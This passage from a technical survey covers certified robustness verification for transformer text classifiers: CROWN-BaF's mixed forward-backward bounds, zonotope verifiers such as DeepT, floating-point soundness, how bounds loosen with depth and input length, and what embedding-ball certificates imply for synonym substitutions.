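Shi and colleagues divide a transformer into $m$ sub-layers, each containing the neurons after one operation, at $n$ positions. A fully backward verifier needs coefficient matrices for every pair of sub-layers and, because of attention, for every pair of positions, so their number is of order $m^2n^2$. CROWN-BaF avoids most of them by working backwards everywhere except inside attention. For a given $\epsilon$, it does the following:

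1. It treats the embeddings at the $t$ perturbed positions as variables and all others as constants.
2. For a sub-layer outside attention, it traces the neurons back to the output of the nearest earlier attention layer, or to the input if there is none. These sub-layers process each position separately, so the computation never leaves the position where it started.
3. At the attention output, it substitutes stored linear bounds that are already written in terms of the perturbed embeddings. This skips all earlier sub-layers.
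4. It converts the linear bounds into numbers with CROWN's formula for a ball, applied to each perturbed position separately.
5. On reaching an attention layer, it takes the linear bounds on queries, keys and values and carries them forwards through the scores, the exponentials, their sum, the reciprocal, the attention weights and the weighted sum of values. It stores the result for step 3.
6. It bounds the margin in the same way as any other neuron.

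A binary search then repeats the whole procedure to find the largest $\epsilon$ with a positive margin.

The sign rule also applies inside attention. Suppose one input $t$ varies between $-1$ and $1$, a key entry is $k = t$, and earlier layers give $2 + t \le q \le 2.5 + t$ for a query entry. Then $q$ lies in $[1, 3.5]$, and one lower plane for the product is $qk \ge -q + k + 1$. The coefficient of $q$ is negative, so the verifier substitutes the upper bound on $q$ and gets a lower bound of $-(2.5 + t) + t + 1 = -1.5$, which is the exact minimum of $qk$ in this example.

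Step 2 stays within one position, so it needs only order $m^2n$ matrices, and the forward part adds order $mn$ more. For 32 tokens, each pair of sub-layers outside attention needs 32 matrices instead of 1,024.

The saving depends on $t$, the number of words that can change, because a forward matrix has one column for every coordinate of every perturbed embedding. Shi and colleagues justify assuming a small $t$ by pointing out that attacks people fail to notice may change only a few words. If every word can change, each forward matrix is $n$ times as wide as it is when only one can, and the storage for the forward part grows with $n^2$ again.

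To measure what the mixture gains and loses, Shi and colleagues compared it with fully forward and fully backward versions. They cut the hidden sizes by 75%, because the fully backward version was too expensive for their usual models, and perturbed one word at a time. The average certified radii and computation times were:

| Dataset and norm | Fully forward | Fully backward | CROWN-BaF |
|---|---|---|---|
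| Yelp, $\ell_1$ | 2.173 (12.6 s) | 3.737 (141.4 s) | 3.729 (24.0 s) |
| Yelp, $\ell_2$ | 0.599 (12.4 s) | 0.947 (140.4 s) | 0.946 (26.0 s) |
| Yelp, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.084 (12.6 s) | 0.136 (143.9 s) | 0.136 (26.4 s) |
| SST, $\ell_1$ | 1.592 (13.7 s) | 1.961 (177.6 s) | 1.961 (26.5 s) |
| SST, $\ell_2$ | 0.366 (12.6 s) | 0.439 (178.8 s) | 0.439 (24.3 s) |
| SST, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.050 (14.6 s) | 0.061 (181.3 s) | 0.061 (24.3 s) |

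CROWN-BaF runs five to seven times faster than the fully backward version, and its radii are at most 0.2% smaller. The fully forward version takes roughly half as long as CROWN-BaF, but its radii are 17% to 19% smaller than the fully backward ones on SST and 37% to 42% smaller on Yelp.

These results may overstate how well the mixture works in deeper networks. Shi and colleagues do not give the number of layers for this comparison, and if the model had only one attention layer, the forward part ran only once. In a deeper network, the bounds pass through several forward stages, and each can lose cancellations that a fully backward computation would keep.

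### Zonotopes and the growing list of noise symbols

A zonotope verifier such as DeepT also works forwards, but it avoids the loss in the small example above. The zonotope for the ReLU is $h = 0.5 + \eta_1 + 0.5\eta_2$, where $\eta_2$ covers the relaxation error. Both $y_1$ and $y_2$ contain the same $\eta_2$, so the error cancels and the margin is exactly 1. A forward linear bound keeps only two lines per neuron and cannot record that two neurons share an error.

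Tracking every error with its own symbol takes a lot of memory. An attention layer with the original transformer's width of 512, eight heads and 32 tokens needs 24,576 new symbols, one for each attention score and one for each output entry. A full table of these symbols' coefficients for the 16,384 output entries would hold about 400 million numbers. Softmax, the feed-forward part and the next layer would all add more symbols. By comparison, CROWN-BaF's forward bounds for one perturbed word need 512 coefficients per linear bound in every layer.

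DeepT, the verifier from *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers*, limits this growth by merging noise symbols. *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (2019) describes a general way to do this, called DecorrelateMin$_k$. It adds up the absolute coefficients of each symbol over all neurons and keeps the $k$ symbols with the largest totals. The rest, a set $R$, go into a separate error term for each neuron:

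$$b_i' = b_i + \sum_{j \in R} |e_{ij}|,$$

where $e_{ij}$ is the coefficient of symbol $j$ in neuron $i$ and $b_i$ is that neuron's existing error term. Each neuron then needs $k + 1$ coefficients besides its centre, however many symbols it had before.

Merging is sound, and it does not change the range of any single neuron. The loss comes later, when neurons combine. Take

$$a = 1 + 0.9\eta_1 + 0.1\eta_2, \qquad b = 1 + 0.5\eta_1 + 0.1\eta_2.$$

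The difference $a - b$ is $0.4\eta_1$, which lies between $-0.4$ and $0.4$. If the verifier merges $\eta_2$, each neuron gets an independent error of size $0.1$. The ranges of $a$ and $b$ stay the same, but the range of $a - b$ widens to $[-0.6, 0.6]$.

The rule for choosing symbols is a heuristic that ranks them by their current size, but keeping a small symbol can matter more than keeping a large one if later layers would cancel the small one. If a verifier merges symbols in only one branch of a residual connection, they can no longer cancel against the other branch. Merging before the branches split avoids this because both branches then inherit the same new errors.

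Creating fewer symbols also saves memory. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) studies networks that round each neuron to an integer and then clamp it to a fixed range. Bounding these two steps together takes one new symbol instead of two and gives tighter bounds.

### Arbitrary computation graphs

CROWN-BaF's procedure is specific to one architecture, and changing the network may require a new derivation. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) automated the derivation in a software library, auto_LiRPA, described in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*. They compare the library to automatic differentiation, which freed researchers from deriving gradients by hand.

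The library represents a network as a graph in which each node is an input or an operation. Each type of operation needs one rule for turning a linear bound on its output into a linear bound on its inputs. The backward algorithm for a lower bound maintains an inequality over all nodes,

$$\sum_i A_i h_i + d \;\le\; h_{\text{out}}.$$

Initially, $A_{\text{out}}$ is the identity matrix and all other coefficients are zero. The algorithm repeatedly picks a node, applies its rule, adds the resulting coefficients to those of the node's inputs, and sets the node's own coefficients to zero. The inequality remains true after every step. When only the network's inputs have non-zero coefficients, the inequality is a linear bound on the output, as the soundness theorem of Xu and colleagues states.

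**Residual connections.** In a residual connection, one vector feeds two later operations. The algorithm processes every later node that uses this vector and adds the coefficients from both paths before moving further back. For example, suppose $x$ lies in $[-1, 1]$ and the attention branch has the lower bound $-0.8x - 0.1$. Adding the residual path gives $0.2x - 0.1$, which is at least $-0.3$. Bounding the two paths separately gives a looser lower bound of $-1 - 0.9 = -1.9$.

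If the verifier did not wait, the result would still be sound but could be much looser. For example, if a ReLU received coefficient 1 from one path and $-1$ from the other, the verifier would use the ReLU's lower line for the first and its upper line for the second. When the verifier waits, the coefficients sum to zero and it needs neither line.

**Normalisation.** Layer normalisation needs no special treatment on a graph because it breaks down into averages, subtractions, squares, a square root, a reciprocal and products. Shi and colleagues give linear bounds for each nonlinear step. Their lower bound on the square of an entry's deviation from the mean is the constant 0 whenever that deviation can be positive or negative. If this is true of all the entries, the verifier's lower limit on the variance is the small constant $\epsilon_0$. With $\epsilon_0 = 10^{-5}$, its upper limit on the reciprocal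 of the standard deviation is then about 316. The true normalised entries can't exceed $\sqrt{d - 1}$ in absolute value, or about 16 for a width of 256, but bounding each step separately doesn't capture this limit. For this reason, Shi and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation from the models in their main experiments.

**Masks.** A mask stops a position from attending to certain others, such as later words in GPT-2. Rezazadeh and Davoodi's score formula adds a fixed term $\mu_{ij}$ to the scaled dot product, and a mask can set this term to 0 for visible positions and to a very large negative number for blocked ones. Adding a constant changes only the constant part of a linear bound, so it doesn't make the bound looser. If the program uses minus infinity instead, the formula for the line above an exponential no longer works, but the verifier can leave the blocked positions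 out of the row. A mask that hides later words also reduces the uncertainty. For example, if only the last word can change, the vectors at all earlier positions are known exactly.

A graph tool still has to choose how to get the ranges of the hidden neurons. Running a full backward computation for each is expensive, so Xu and colleagues also offer two cheaper mixtures:

| Method | Ranges of hidden neurons | Bound on the output |
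|---|---|---|
| Fully backward | Backward to the input from each one | Backward |
| CROWN-BaF | Backward to the nearest attention layer, forward inside attention | Backward to the last attention layer |
| Forward + backward | Forward | Backward |
| IBP + backward | Intervals | Backward |

They compared some of these methods on SST-2 classifiers that had been trained in the ordinary way, allowing an attacker to replace words with synonyms. The transformer classified 82.0% of unchanged sentences correctly. With one replacement allowed, IBP verified 0.6% of the test sentences, forward bounds 60.6%, and forward + backward 65.0%. With up to six replacements, IBP verified 0.6%, forward bounds 35.0%, and forward + backward 38.7%. Most of the gain over intervals comes from using linear functions, and the final backward pass adds about four percentage points. On an LSTM with 84.9% accuracy, none of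 the three methods verified more than 0.6%.

### Real arithmetic and floating-point programs

The soundness theorem of Xu and colleagues and the formulas of CROWN-BaF assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Rounding can cause errors in both the verifier and the network it checks.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) uses the sum $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ to illustrate the problem. In double precision with rounding downwards, a computer that works from left to right gets 0, because $2^{53} + 1$ has no exact representation and is rounded to $2^{53}$. If the computer subtracts first, it gets 1. A network's output can therefore depend on the order in which a program adds up its terms, which may differ between the verifier and the deployed system, or between two graphics processors.

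Floating-point errors can produce false certificates. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) searched efficiently for inputs to a pretrained network that contradict a complete verifier's robustness claims. They also constructed networks whose architecture and weights make an incomplete verifier give wrong results. Incomplete methods usually have some slack because their bounds are loose, but that slack doesn't guarantee correct results on a network built to exploit rounding.

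Outward rounding, which DeepZ uses, accounts for the verifier's own rounding errors, so whatever the verifier proves is true of the network in real arithmetic. The tool in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) also rounds outwards, but only on CPUs, and users can turn this off for speed.

The deployed program still does its own rounding, so a proof about the real-valued network may not apply to it. GPUPoly, the verifier in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020), also accounts for this rounding. It stores each coefficient of a linear bound as an interval and rounds the two ends in opposite directions. In every sum, it also moves the terms to the next representable number, which covers any order of addition and any rounding mode the network might use. This doubles the memory, more than doubles the number of operations, and prevents the use of standard fast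 libraries for matrix multiplication.

Bounding the difference between the two networks separately takes less computation. If the program's margin never differs from the real-valued margin by more than $E$ on the perturbation set, a certified lower bound above $E$ on the real-valued margin also certifies the program. Debbas and colleagues compute such limits for quantised networks, which store numbers as small integers and so round far more coarsely. On a benchmark of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, their more precise method gave error limits 70% to 85% narrower than those from an earlier symbolic method for the two smallest perturbation sets, but the earlier method was tighter for larger ones. Their methods cover only feed-forward ReLU networks, so attention would need its own analysis.

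For transformer certificates, rounding matters most at the certified radius. The binary search increases $\epsilon$ until the lower bound on the margin is barely above zero, where a tiny error can make a failed proof look successful. The true margin there is often well above zero because the bounds are loose, so a false certificate is unlikely for an ordinary network. Requiring the lower bound to exceed a proved limit on the rounding error would rule out false certificates caused by rounding, but would make the certified radius slightly smaller.

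Outward rounding cannot fix a bounding rule that is wrong, as with *GaLileo*'s softmax planes. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* addresses such errors. Developers write a verifier's rules in a small language called ConstraintFlow, and a procedure called ProveSound tries to prove that each rule contains every value the operation can produce. ProveSound succeeded for the affine rules of several verifiers, including DeepZ.

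## How bounds loosen with depth and sequence length

As in recurrent networks, each relaxation in a transformer widens the ranges that enter the next one, so an early error makes later steps less precise. There is strong evidence that depth loosens the bounds, but weaker evidence that sequence length does, because most experiments change other things along with the length.

### Comparing a proof with an attack

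Researchers estimate looseness by dividing the certified radius by the attack bound. This certified share is a product of two factors:

$$\frac{\text{certified radius}}{\text{attack bound}} = \frac{\text{certified radius}}{\text{true radius}} \times \frac{\text{true radius}}{\text{attack bound}}.$$

A loose proof lowers the first factor, and a weak attack lowers the second. A share of 50% could mean that the attack was perfect but the verifier proved only half of the true radius, or that the proof was perfect but the closest adversarial example the attack found was at twice the true radius.

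Results from Shi and colleagues show how much the choice of attack can affect the certified share of the attack bound. On their one-layer Yelp model, CROWN-BaF certified 48% of the attack bound in the $\ell_2$ norm but only 13% in the $\ell_1$ norm, with the same attack method. The $\ell_1$ norm limits the total change over all coordinates, so the most efficient attack would change only the few coordinates to which the model is most sensitive. This attack instead replaces one word with another, which typically changes most of the embedding's coordinates. The attack bound is therefore probably much further above the true radius in the $\ell_1$ norm than in the $\ell_2$ norm.

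A low share is therefore weak evidence of a loose proof. The evidence is stronger if the share falls with depth while the attack stays the same and the attack bound barely changes.

### Why errors compound

If every number entering an attention layer has a range of half-width $r$, we can roughly calculate the width of the layer's output ranges.

1. **Queries, keys and values.** Each entry is a weighted sum of the inputs, so its half-width is at most $\alpha r$, where $\alpha$ is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of the three matrices.
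2. **Scores.** With these half-widths, the mean gap of a score is at most $\sqrt{d_k}\,\alpha^2 r^2$.
3. **Attention weights.** Let $\sigma$ be the half-width of the scores. The numerator of a weight can change by a factor of at most $e^{\sigma}$, and so can the denominator, so the weight can change by a factor of at most $e^{2\sigma}$ in either direction. Because the weights sum to one, their half-widths add up to at most $\sinh(2\sigma)$, which is about $2\sigma$ for narrow ranges.
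4. **Weighted sum.** The mean gaps of the products of weights and values add up to at most $\alpha r \sinh(2\sigma)$, or about $2\sigma\alpha r$.

For narrow ranges, $\sigma$ is roughly proportional to $r$, so the errors in steps 2 and 4 both grow with $r^2$. The rest of the layer mostly multiplies the widths by constants. Relaxing a ReLU whose input can take either sign also adds an error proportional to the width. Together this gives the recursion

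$$r_{\ell+1} \approx A\,r_\ell + B\,r_\ell^2,$$

where $r_\ell$ is the half-width entering layer $\ell$. The coefficient $A$ is the factor by which the layer stretches narrow ranges, and $B$ collects the errors from products and softmax. The recursion is a simplification, since it uses one width for all neurons and leaves out correlations between them.

To see what it predicts, let $B = 1$ and suppose that a proof succeeds if the final half-width is at most 1. Suppose also that the real network does not stretch its inputs at all, so that the true radius is 1 at every depth. The certified radius is then the largest starting width that passes:

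| Layers | Certified radius, $A = 1$ | Certified radius, $A = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 0.043 |
| 12 | 0.09 | 0.0036 |

With $A = 1$, all of the loss comes from the squared term, and the radius is roughly inversely proportional to the depth. With $A = 1.5$, the bounds widen by half in every layer even though the network does not amplify perturbations that much, for example because the verifier does not account for cancellations. The radius then shrinks by a nearly constant factor with each added layer.

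The squared term also makes bounds loosen quickly as $\epsilon$ grows. On an image classifier with a single attention layer, Rezazadeh and Davoodi found that CROWN's average lower bound on the margin fell from 1.9 at $\epsilon = 0.02$ to −8.3 at 0.03 and −74.5 at 0.05. The bound fell by about 10 over the first 0.01 and then by about 33 per 0.01, whereas the rate would be constant if the error were proportional to the width.

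Tests on very small attention problems show how much a single extra stage can loosen a bound. With a ReLU stage after the attention, the gap between the lower bound and the true minimum was 0.625, and all of it came from relaxing the steps after the attention. The gaps were smaller in the two problems without such a stage (0.205 and 0.379), although the three problems differ in other ways too.

### From one layer to twelve

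Shi and colleagues trained models with one, two and three layers and let one word's embedding move within a Euclidean ball. The averages below come from 10 correctly classified test sentences of at most 32 words for each model:

| Dataset and layers | Attack bound | CROWN-BaF radius | Certified share | IBP radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 | 1.005 | 0.483 | 48% | $3.1 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Yelp, 2 | 1.103 | 0.149 | 14% | $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
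| Yelp, 3 | 1.090 | 0.072 | 7% | $7.1 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| SST, 1 | 0.658 | 0.454 | 69% | $2.7 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| SST, 2 | 0.628 | 0.315 | 50% | $3.8 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| SST, 3 | 0.590 | 0.173 | 29% | $6.7 \times 10^{-10}$ |

From one layer to three, the certified radius shrinks by a factor of 6.7 on Yelp and 2.6 on SST, while the attack bound changes by about 10% or less and accuracy hardly changes. Most of the fall in the certified share therefore probably comes from looser bounds. Alternatively, deeper models could have points near the original embedding that change the prediction but match no real word, which this attack would miss.

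Shi and colleagues considered their gaps reasonable because attack bounds for feed-forward networks were about ten times as large as the radii that earlier verifiers certified. The three-layer Yelp model exceeds that, with a ratio of 15.

The IBP radii fall by a factor of between 300 and 1,400 with each added layer. IBP sums the absolute values of the weights, so positive and negative contributions never cancel. Take a neuron with 256 inputs and weights of random sign and typical size 1/16. If the inputs change independently by about $r$, the neuron also changes by about $r$, but its interval widens to about $13r$. After two such matrices in a row, the interval has grown about 160 times as much as the typical change, and after three, about 2,100 times as much. A transformer layer has four such matrices on the path through its values and its feed-forward part, so $A$ in the recursion is very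 large for IBP.

When only one word can change, the first layer's queries and keys are uncertain only at that word's position. In each head, only the changed word's score with itself multiplies two uncertain numbers. Every other score has at least one known factor, so its linear bound is exact. From the second layer on, all positions are uncertain, so for a sentence of 32 words the number of scores per head that need a relaxation rises from 1 to 1,024. This suggests that the second layer loosens the bounds more than the first. The Yelp results fit this, since the radius falls by a factor of 3.2 with the second layer and 2.1 with the third, but the SST results do not, with factors of 1.4 and 1.8.

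How quickly the radius shrinks with depth also differs between experiments. When Huang and colleagues tested models of the same size, the average radius with the original product planes shrank by a factor of only 2.4 on Yelp and 1.7 on SST from one layer to three. Different training runs and test sentences may explain the difference. The direction of propagation may also contribute, which matters for the dispute about DeepT below.

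*GaLileo* tests deeper models. On SST, CROWN-BaF's average radius fell by a factor of 3.9 from three layers to six and 17 from six to 12. In the table for the recursion, the corresponding factors are 1.8 and 2.0 for $A = 1$, and 3.9 and 12 for $A = 1.5$. Products alone would not produce such a steep fall, so the bounds must also stretch from layer to layer, or the deeper models must actually be more sensitive. These explanations are hard to separate without attack bounds for these models. On Yelp, the radius fell more steeply, by a factor of 23 from three layers to six.

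Because errors compound, an improvement in one layer also helps all the later ones. Huang and colleagues measured this in a three-layer network, which has six places where attention multiplies uncertain quantities. They fixed the radius at 0.3 and compared the average width of the ranges at each place. Adjustable planes gave narrower ranges than the original planes, and the advantage grew towards the later layers. This radius is larger than the average that any of their methods certified for three layers, so the ranges they measured are often already too wide for a proof.

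### The dispute over DeepT

*Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* reports a 28-fold gain for DeepT. This seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues' view that DeepT is more efficient than Shi and colleagues' backward propagation but no more precise.

The abstract with the 28-fold figure gives neither a baseline nor a depth, but the results above narrow down both. The baseline is probably CROWN-BaF, published the year before, rather than IBP, because CROWN-BaF already beats IBP by a factor of more than 1,000 on one-layer models.

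The 28-fold gain over CROWN-BaF more likely describes networks deeper than three layers, because no sound verifier can exceed the attack bounds. On the three-layer SST model, the attack bound is 3.4 times CROWN-BaF's radius in the $\ell_2$ norm and 7.6 times in the $\ell_1$ norm, so a 28-fold gain is impossible there. On the three-layer Yelp model, the ratio is 15 in the $\ell_2$ norm, about 31 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm and about 53 in the $\ell_1$ norm. A 28-fold gain would require DeepT to certify about 90% of the attack bound in the $\ell_\infty$ norm and 53% in the $\ell_1$ norm, where the attack is probably weak, so the $\ell_1$ result does not rule out three layers. At twelve layers, multiplying CROWN-BaF's SST radius of 0.0042 by 28 gives about 0.12, well below the attack bounds of around 0.6 on the shallower SST models.

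Huang and colleagues seem to have a different baseline in mind. They describe the method of Shi and colleagues as working backwards from each layer, one layer at a time, until it reaches the input, but CROWN-BaF switches to forward propagation inside attention. The description and the remark about efficiency both fit the much slower, fully backward version. Huang and colleagues' own experiments also stop at three layers.

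If this reading is right, both claims can be true. At every attention layer, CROWN-BaF can lose cancellations that DeepT and a fully backward verifier would keep. DeepT and the fully backward verifier could then both certify much larger radii than CROWN-BaF on a 12-layer model, even if DeepT is no better than the fully backward verifier.

It would also mean that in deep networks, how bounds are propagated matters more than which product planes are used. With six layers, the planes of Liu and colleagues certify a radius at most 3.6 times CROWN-BaF's, while DeepT's average gain is 28-fold, though probably on deeper models.

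### What a longer input changes

A longer input brings more products and longer softmax rows. It may also bring more perturbed positions.

Doubling the number of tokens quadruples the number of attention scores but does not loosen the bounds on any one score, because each is still a sum of $d_k$ products. The weighted sum of values gains one product per token, but its error still has a limit. Extra tokens make each weight smaller and narrow its range, and if every score lies in $[-\sigma, \sigma]$, the half-widths of the weight ranges in a row add up to at most $\sinh(2\sigma)$ for any number of tokens. For $\sigma = 1$, the half-widths of the exact ranges add up to 1.1 for 3 tokens, 3.0 for 32 and never more than 3.63.

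This limit depends on the score ranges staying the same. If a longer input also widens those ranges, the limit rises, and for wide ranges it rises exponentially.

Letting more words change makes the certified radius smaller, but that alone is not looseness, since the true radius shrinks as well. If two words affect the margin equally and the margin is close to linear, allowing both to change halves the true radius. Shi and colleagues found about this much. The averages for a Euclidean ball around each word were:

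| Dataset and layers | Radius, one word | Radius, two words | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 | 0.483 | 0.290 | 0.60 |
| Yelp, 2 | 0.149 | 0.078 | 0.52 |
| Yelp, 3 | 0.072 | 0.035 | 0.49 |
| SST, 1 | 0.454 | 0.229 | 0.50 |
| SST, 2 | 0.315 | 0.149 | 0.47 |
| SST, 3 | 0.173 | 0.083 | 0.48 |

The comparison is rough because the sentences had at most 16 words in the two-word tests and at most 32 in the others. The two-word tests also have no attack bounds, since trying every pair of replacements takes too long. Huang and colleagues left out tests with more than three perturbed positions because the radii become too small to compare methods.

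### Longer softmax rows

Rezazadeh and Davoodi varied the length of the softmax row on random attention problems with no further layers. They ran 600 trials at each length with $\epsilon = 0.02$, and compared their exact solution for separate score ranges, Vertex-Softmax, with the LSE bounds of Wei and colleagues. Adding the gap to the average lower bound also gives the average margin after the best attack:

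| Tokens in the row | Margin after the best attack | Vertex-Softmax lower bound | Vertex-Softmax gap | LSE gap | Certified by Vertex-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.254 | −0.202 | 0.456 | 0.525 | 18.0% |
| 8 | 0.161 | −0.337 | 0.497 | 0.589 | 5.3% |
| 16 | 0.093 | −0.428 | 0.521 | 0.632 | 0.7% |
| 32 | 0.066 | −0.466 | 0.532 | 0.653 | 0% |
| 64 | 0.031 | −0.509 | 0.541 | 0.671 | 0% |
| 128 | 0.011 | −0.532 | 0.543 | 0.677 | 0% |

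The Vertex-Softmax gap rises with sequence length and then flattens. Going from 4 tokens to 8 adds 0.041, while going from 64 to 128 adds only 0.002.

The looseness levels off as sequences get longer because attention computes a weighted average of the values. The weights are positive and sum to one, so the output lies between the smallest and largest values. Vertex-Softmax also returns a weighted average, but of lower bounds on the values. If each bound is too low by 0.1, the average is too low by 0.1, whether the row has 4 tokens or 128. A plain sum of 128 of these bounds would be too low by 12.8.

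Uncertain scores have a limited effect for the same reason. If all scores lie in $[-1, 1]$ and the values are evenly spaced from 0 to 2, equal weights give an output of 1. The worst-case scores lower it by 0.68 for three tokens and by 0.56 for five, and the reduction approaches 0.46 as the row gets longer. The output would reach 0 only if all the weight were on the token with value 0, but scores in this range always leave some weight on the other tokens.

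A verifier that bounds each weight separately loses part of this protection, because it allows weights that don't sum to one. With scores in $[-\sigma, \sigma]$, the lower limits add up to at least $e^{-2\sigma}$ and the upper limits to at most $e^{2\sigma}$. The resulting error can be large, but it also levels off as the row gets longer.

The certified rate falls from 18% to zero partly because the random problems themselves become harder, so it overstates how much the bounds loosen. Between 4 and 128 tokens, the average lower bound falls by 0.330. The margin left after the best attack shrinks by 0.244, and the gap between that margin and the bound widens by only 0.087. The margin probably shrinks because an average of many random values tends to be close to zero. Training favors large margins, so a trained classifier's certified rate need not fall in the same way. The sweep covers only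 a single attention step, so it cannot show whether longer rows widen the score ranges in later layers.

### When more tokens went with more certificates

In one experiment on real images, the model with more tokens was easier to certify. Rezazadeh and Davoodi trained small classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from ones, with each image cut into either 16 or 49 patches and one token per patch. When each pixel could change by up to 0.03, CROWN certified 20.3% of correctly classified images with 16 tokens and 46.5% with 49. The verifier built on Vertex-Softmax certified 77.8% and 92.5%, respectively.

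This result rules out the rule that more tokens always mean fewer certificates, but it does not show that longer sequences help. Both models see the same 784 pixels, so the model with 49 tokens has smaller patches, of 16 pixels instead of 49. Each entry of a token's embedding is a weighted sum of the pixels in its patch, and fewer pixels give it a narrower interval. If the typical weight is proportional to one over the square root of the number of pixels, as in many common initialisations, the half-widths for the two patch sizes are in the ratio 4 to 7. The mean gap of each product in a score is then about a third as large with 49 tokens, which could easily outweigh the effect of having more scores and longer rows.

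Chance may also explain part of the difference, since the averages cover three training runs for 16 tokens and two for 49, with up to 1,000 and 500 test images per run, respectively. For 49 tokens, replacing CROWN with the newer verifier raised the certified rate by 33 percentage points in one run and 59 in the other. Two models that differ only in random seed can therefore differ by as much as the averages for the two token counts do. Clean accuracy is an unlikely explanation, at 99.2% and 99.3%. Equally accurate models can still differ in robustness, though, and there are no attack bounds to show whether these do. A more controlled test of length would keep the patch size and perturbed pixels fixed and add unperturbed patches.

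## What a guarantee about word embeddings says about text

Most certificates for text classifiers cover changes to the embeddings of one or more words within a ball, but an attacker changes words rather than vectors. Liu and colleagues suggest that there is no need to worry about a synonym substitution if the new word's embedding lies within the certified radius.

### From a ball to a synonym

If the vector for "film" lies inside the certified ball around the vector for "movie", replacing "movie" with "film" cannot change the prediction. But the ball protects against synonym attacks in general only if it is large enough to contain the synonyms. The words inside it must also have similar meanings, because otherwise the prediction ought to change. The attacker must also be limited to replacing words, because the guarantee does not cover changes to their number or order.

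On the one-layer SST model of Shi and colleagues, the certified radius averaged 0.454 and the attack bound 0.658. Because the attack tried every word in the vocabulary, no replacement word closer than the attack bound changes the prediction. The certificate covers a smaller distance, so it adds nothing to the attack's result for single-word replacements.

The nearest synonym may be inside the certified ball or far outside it, because neither number measures the distance to it. A small ball is less likely to contain other words when the space has many dimensions. If the embeddings have 256 coordinates, like the models' hidden layers, a ball of radius 0.454 has about $10^{-41}$ of the volume of a ball of radius 0.658. Words are not spread evenly through the space, so the smaller ball excludes a smaller share of the larger ball's words than of its volume, but that share could still be large.

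The radius also depends on the scale of the embeddings. Suppose a developer multiplies every embedding by ten and makes the model's first step divide them by ten. The model classifies every text as before, but its certified radius is ten times larger. Comparing the radii of two models with different embeddings therefore doesn't show which is more robust to word changes.

Replacing a word with one whose embedding is nearby can change the correct answer. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, note that changing "good" to "best" can alter whether one sentence implies another. They also asked Vicuna, a chatbot, to rephrase a message in which a user says they like chatting to humans and asks "are you one?". One of its answers was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the system is human. If a certified set contains the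 embeddings of both messages, the classifier is guaranteed to give them the same answer, so it must get at least one wrong. A larger certified radius is therefore not always better.

Most points in the ball around a word's embedding match no word, so a classifier may handle every real replacement correctly and still not be certified.

### How much text a certified set contains

Casadio and colleagues call the mismatch between regions of embedding space and the meanings of sentences the embedding gap. They measured it for whole sentences, using Sentence-BERT, a transformer that turns a sentence into one vector, followed by a classifier with 30 inputs and a hidden layer of 128 neurons. Their proofs cover only the classifier, but the geometric problem is the same when verifying a transformer.

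One task was to recognise when users ask whether they are talking to a robot, and the other was to recognise medical questions. The researchers placed a cube around the embedding of each of 3,400 identity questions and 989 medical ones, allowing every coordinate to move by up to $\epsilon$. They then generated new versions of the questions by adding typos and changing words. For the medical questions, they also rewrote whole sentences with a language model called Polyjuice. This gave 144,500 identity questions and 11,209 medical ones.

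They also tried boxes built from text. For each question, they generated several altered versions, embedded them all, rotated the axes to fit the data, and took the smallest box containing the embeddings. The table shows the percentage of sets that each of two verifiers proved and the percentage of new sentences that fell inside any set. ERAN is an incomplete verifier and Marabou is a complete one.

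| Task and set | Proved by ERAN | Proved by Marabou | New sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity, cube with $\epsilon = 0.005$ | 88.7 | – | 1.95 |
| Identity, cube with $\epsilon = 0.05$ | 0.0 | 1.8 | 38.5 |
| Identity, box around word changes | 1.8 | 11.7 | 47.7 |
| Medical, cube with $\epsilon = 0.005$ | 97.9 | – | 0.09 |
| Medical, cube with $\epsilon = 0.05$ | 5.0 | 38.0 | 28.5 |
| Medical, box around Polyjuice rewrites | 50.1 | 61.6 | 28.7 |

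The small cubes are easy to verify but contain almost no text. The 989 medical cubes together contain only 10 of the 11,209 new sentences, so a 98% success rate means little for users. Casadio and colleagues recommend that researchers always report the last column alongside the success rate.

Boxes built from text do better on both measures, and their size does not explain why. The identity boxes have about the same average volume as the larger cubes, and the Polyjuice boxes are about 200 times bigger than the larger medical cubes, yet the verifiers prove more of these boxes than of the cubes. The boxes are wide in the directions in which rewording moves a sentence and narrow in the others. The identity boxes cover about $6 \times 10^{-23}$ of the volume of a box around the whole dataset, but contain nearly half of the new sentences.

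The last column counts every box, whether or not a verifier proved it, so Casadio and colleagues overstate the result when they describe these sentences as lying inside verified boxes. For this network, Marabou proved only 11.7% of the identity boxes, so the share of new sentences with a guarantee is probably much lower than 47.7%. The test also favours these boxes somewhat, because the new sentences come partly from the same kinds of change that Casadio and colleagues used to build the boxes.

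### Sets built from a synonym list

A more direct approach is to list the allowed replacements for each word and choose a perturbation set that contains them all, so it no longer matters how far a ball around the word's embedding reaches. The replacements must still preserve the meaning, but unlike a ball, a list of words is something people can read and correct.

The shape of the set affects the bound. Suppose a word has the embedding $(0, 0)$, its two synonyms have embeddings $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 2)$, and the margin contains the term $x_1 - x_2$, which is zero for all three words. A ball around the original word needs a radius of 2.83 to reach the farther synonym, and it gives a lower bound of $-4$ on the term. The smallest box containing all three embeddings gives $-2$. A zonotope with one noise symbol, $(1 + \eta, 1 + \eta)$, gives the exact value because the three points lie on a line.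 The embeddings of real synonyms rarely do, so a zonotope would usually need more symbols and would also contain points that match no word.

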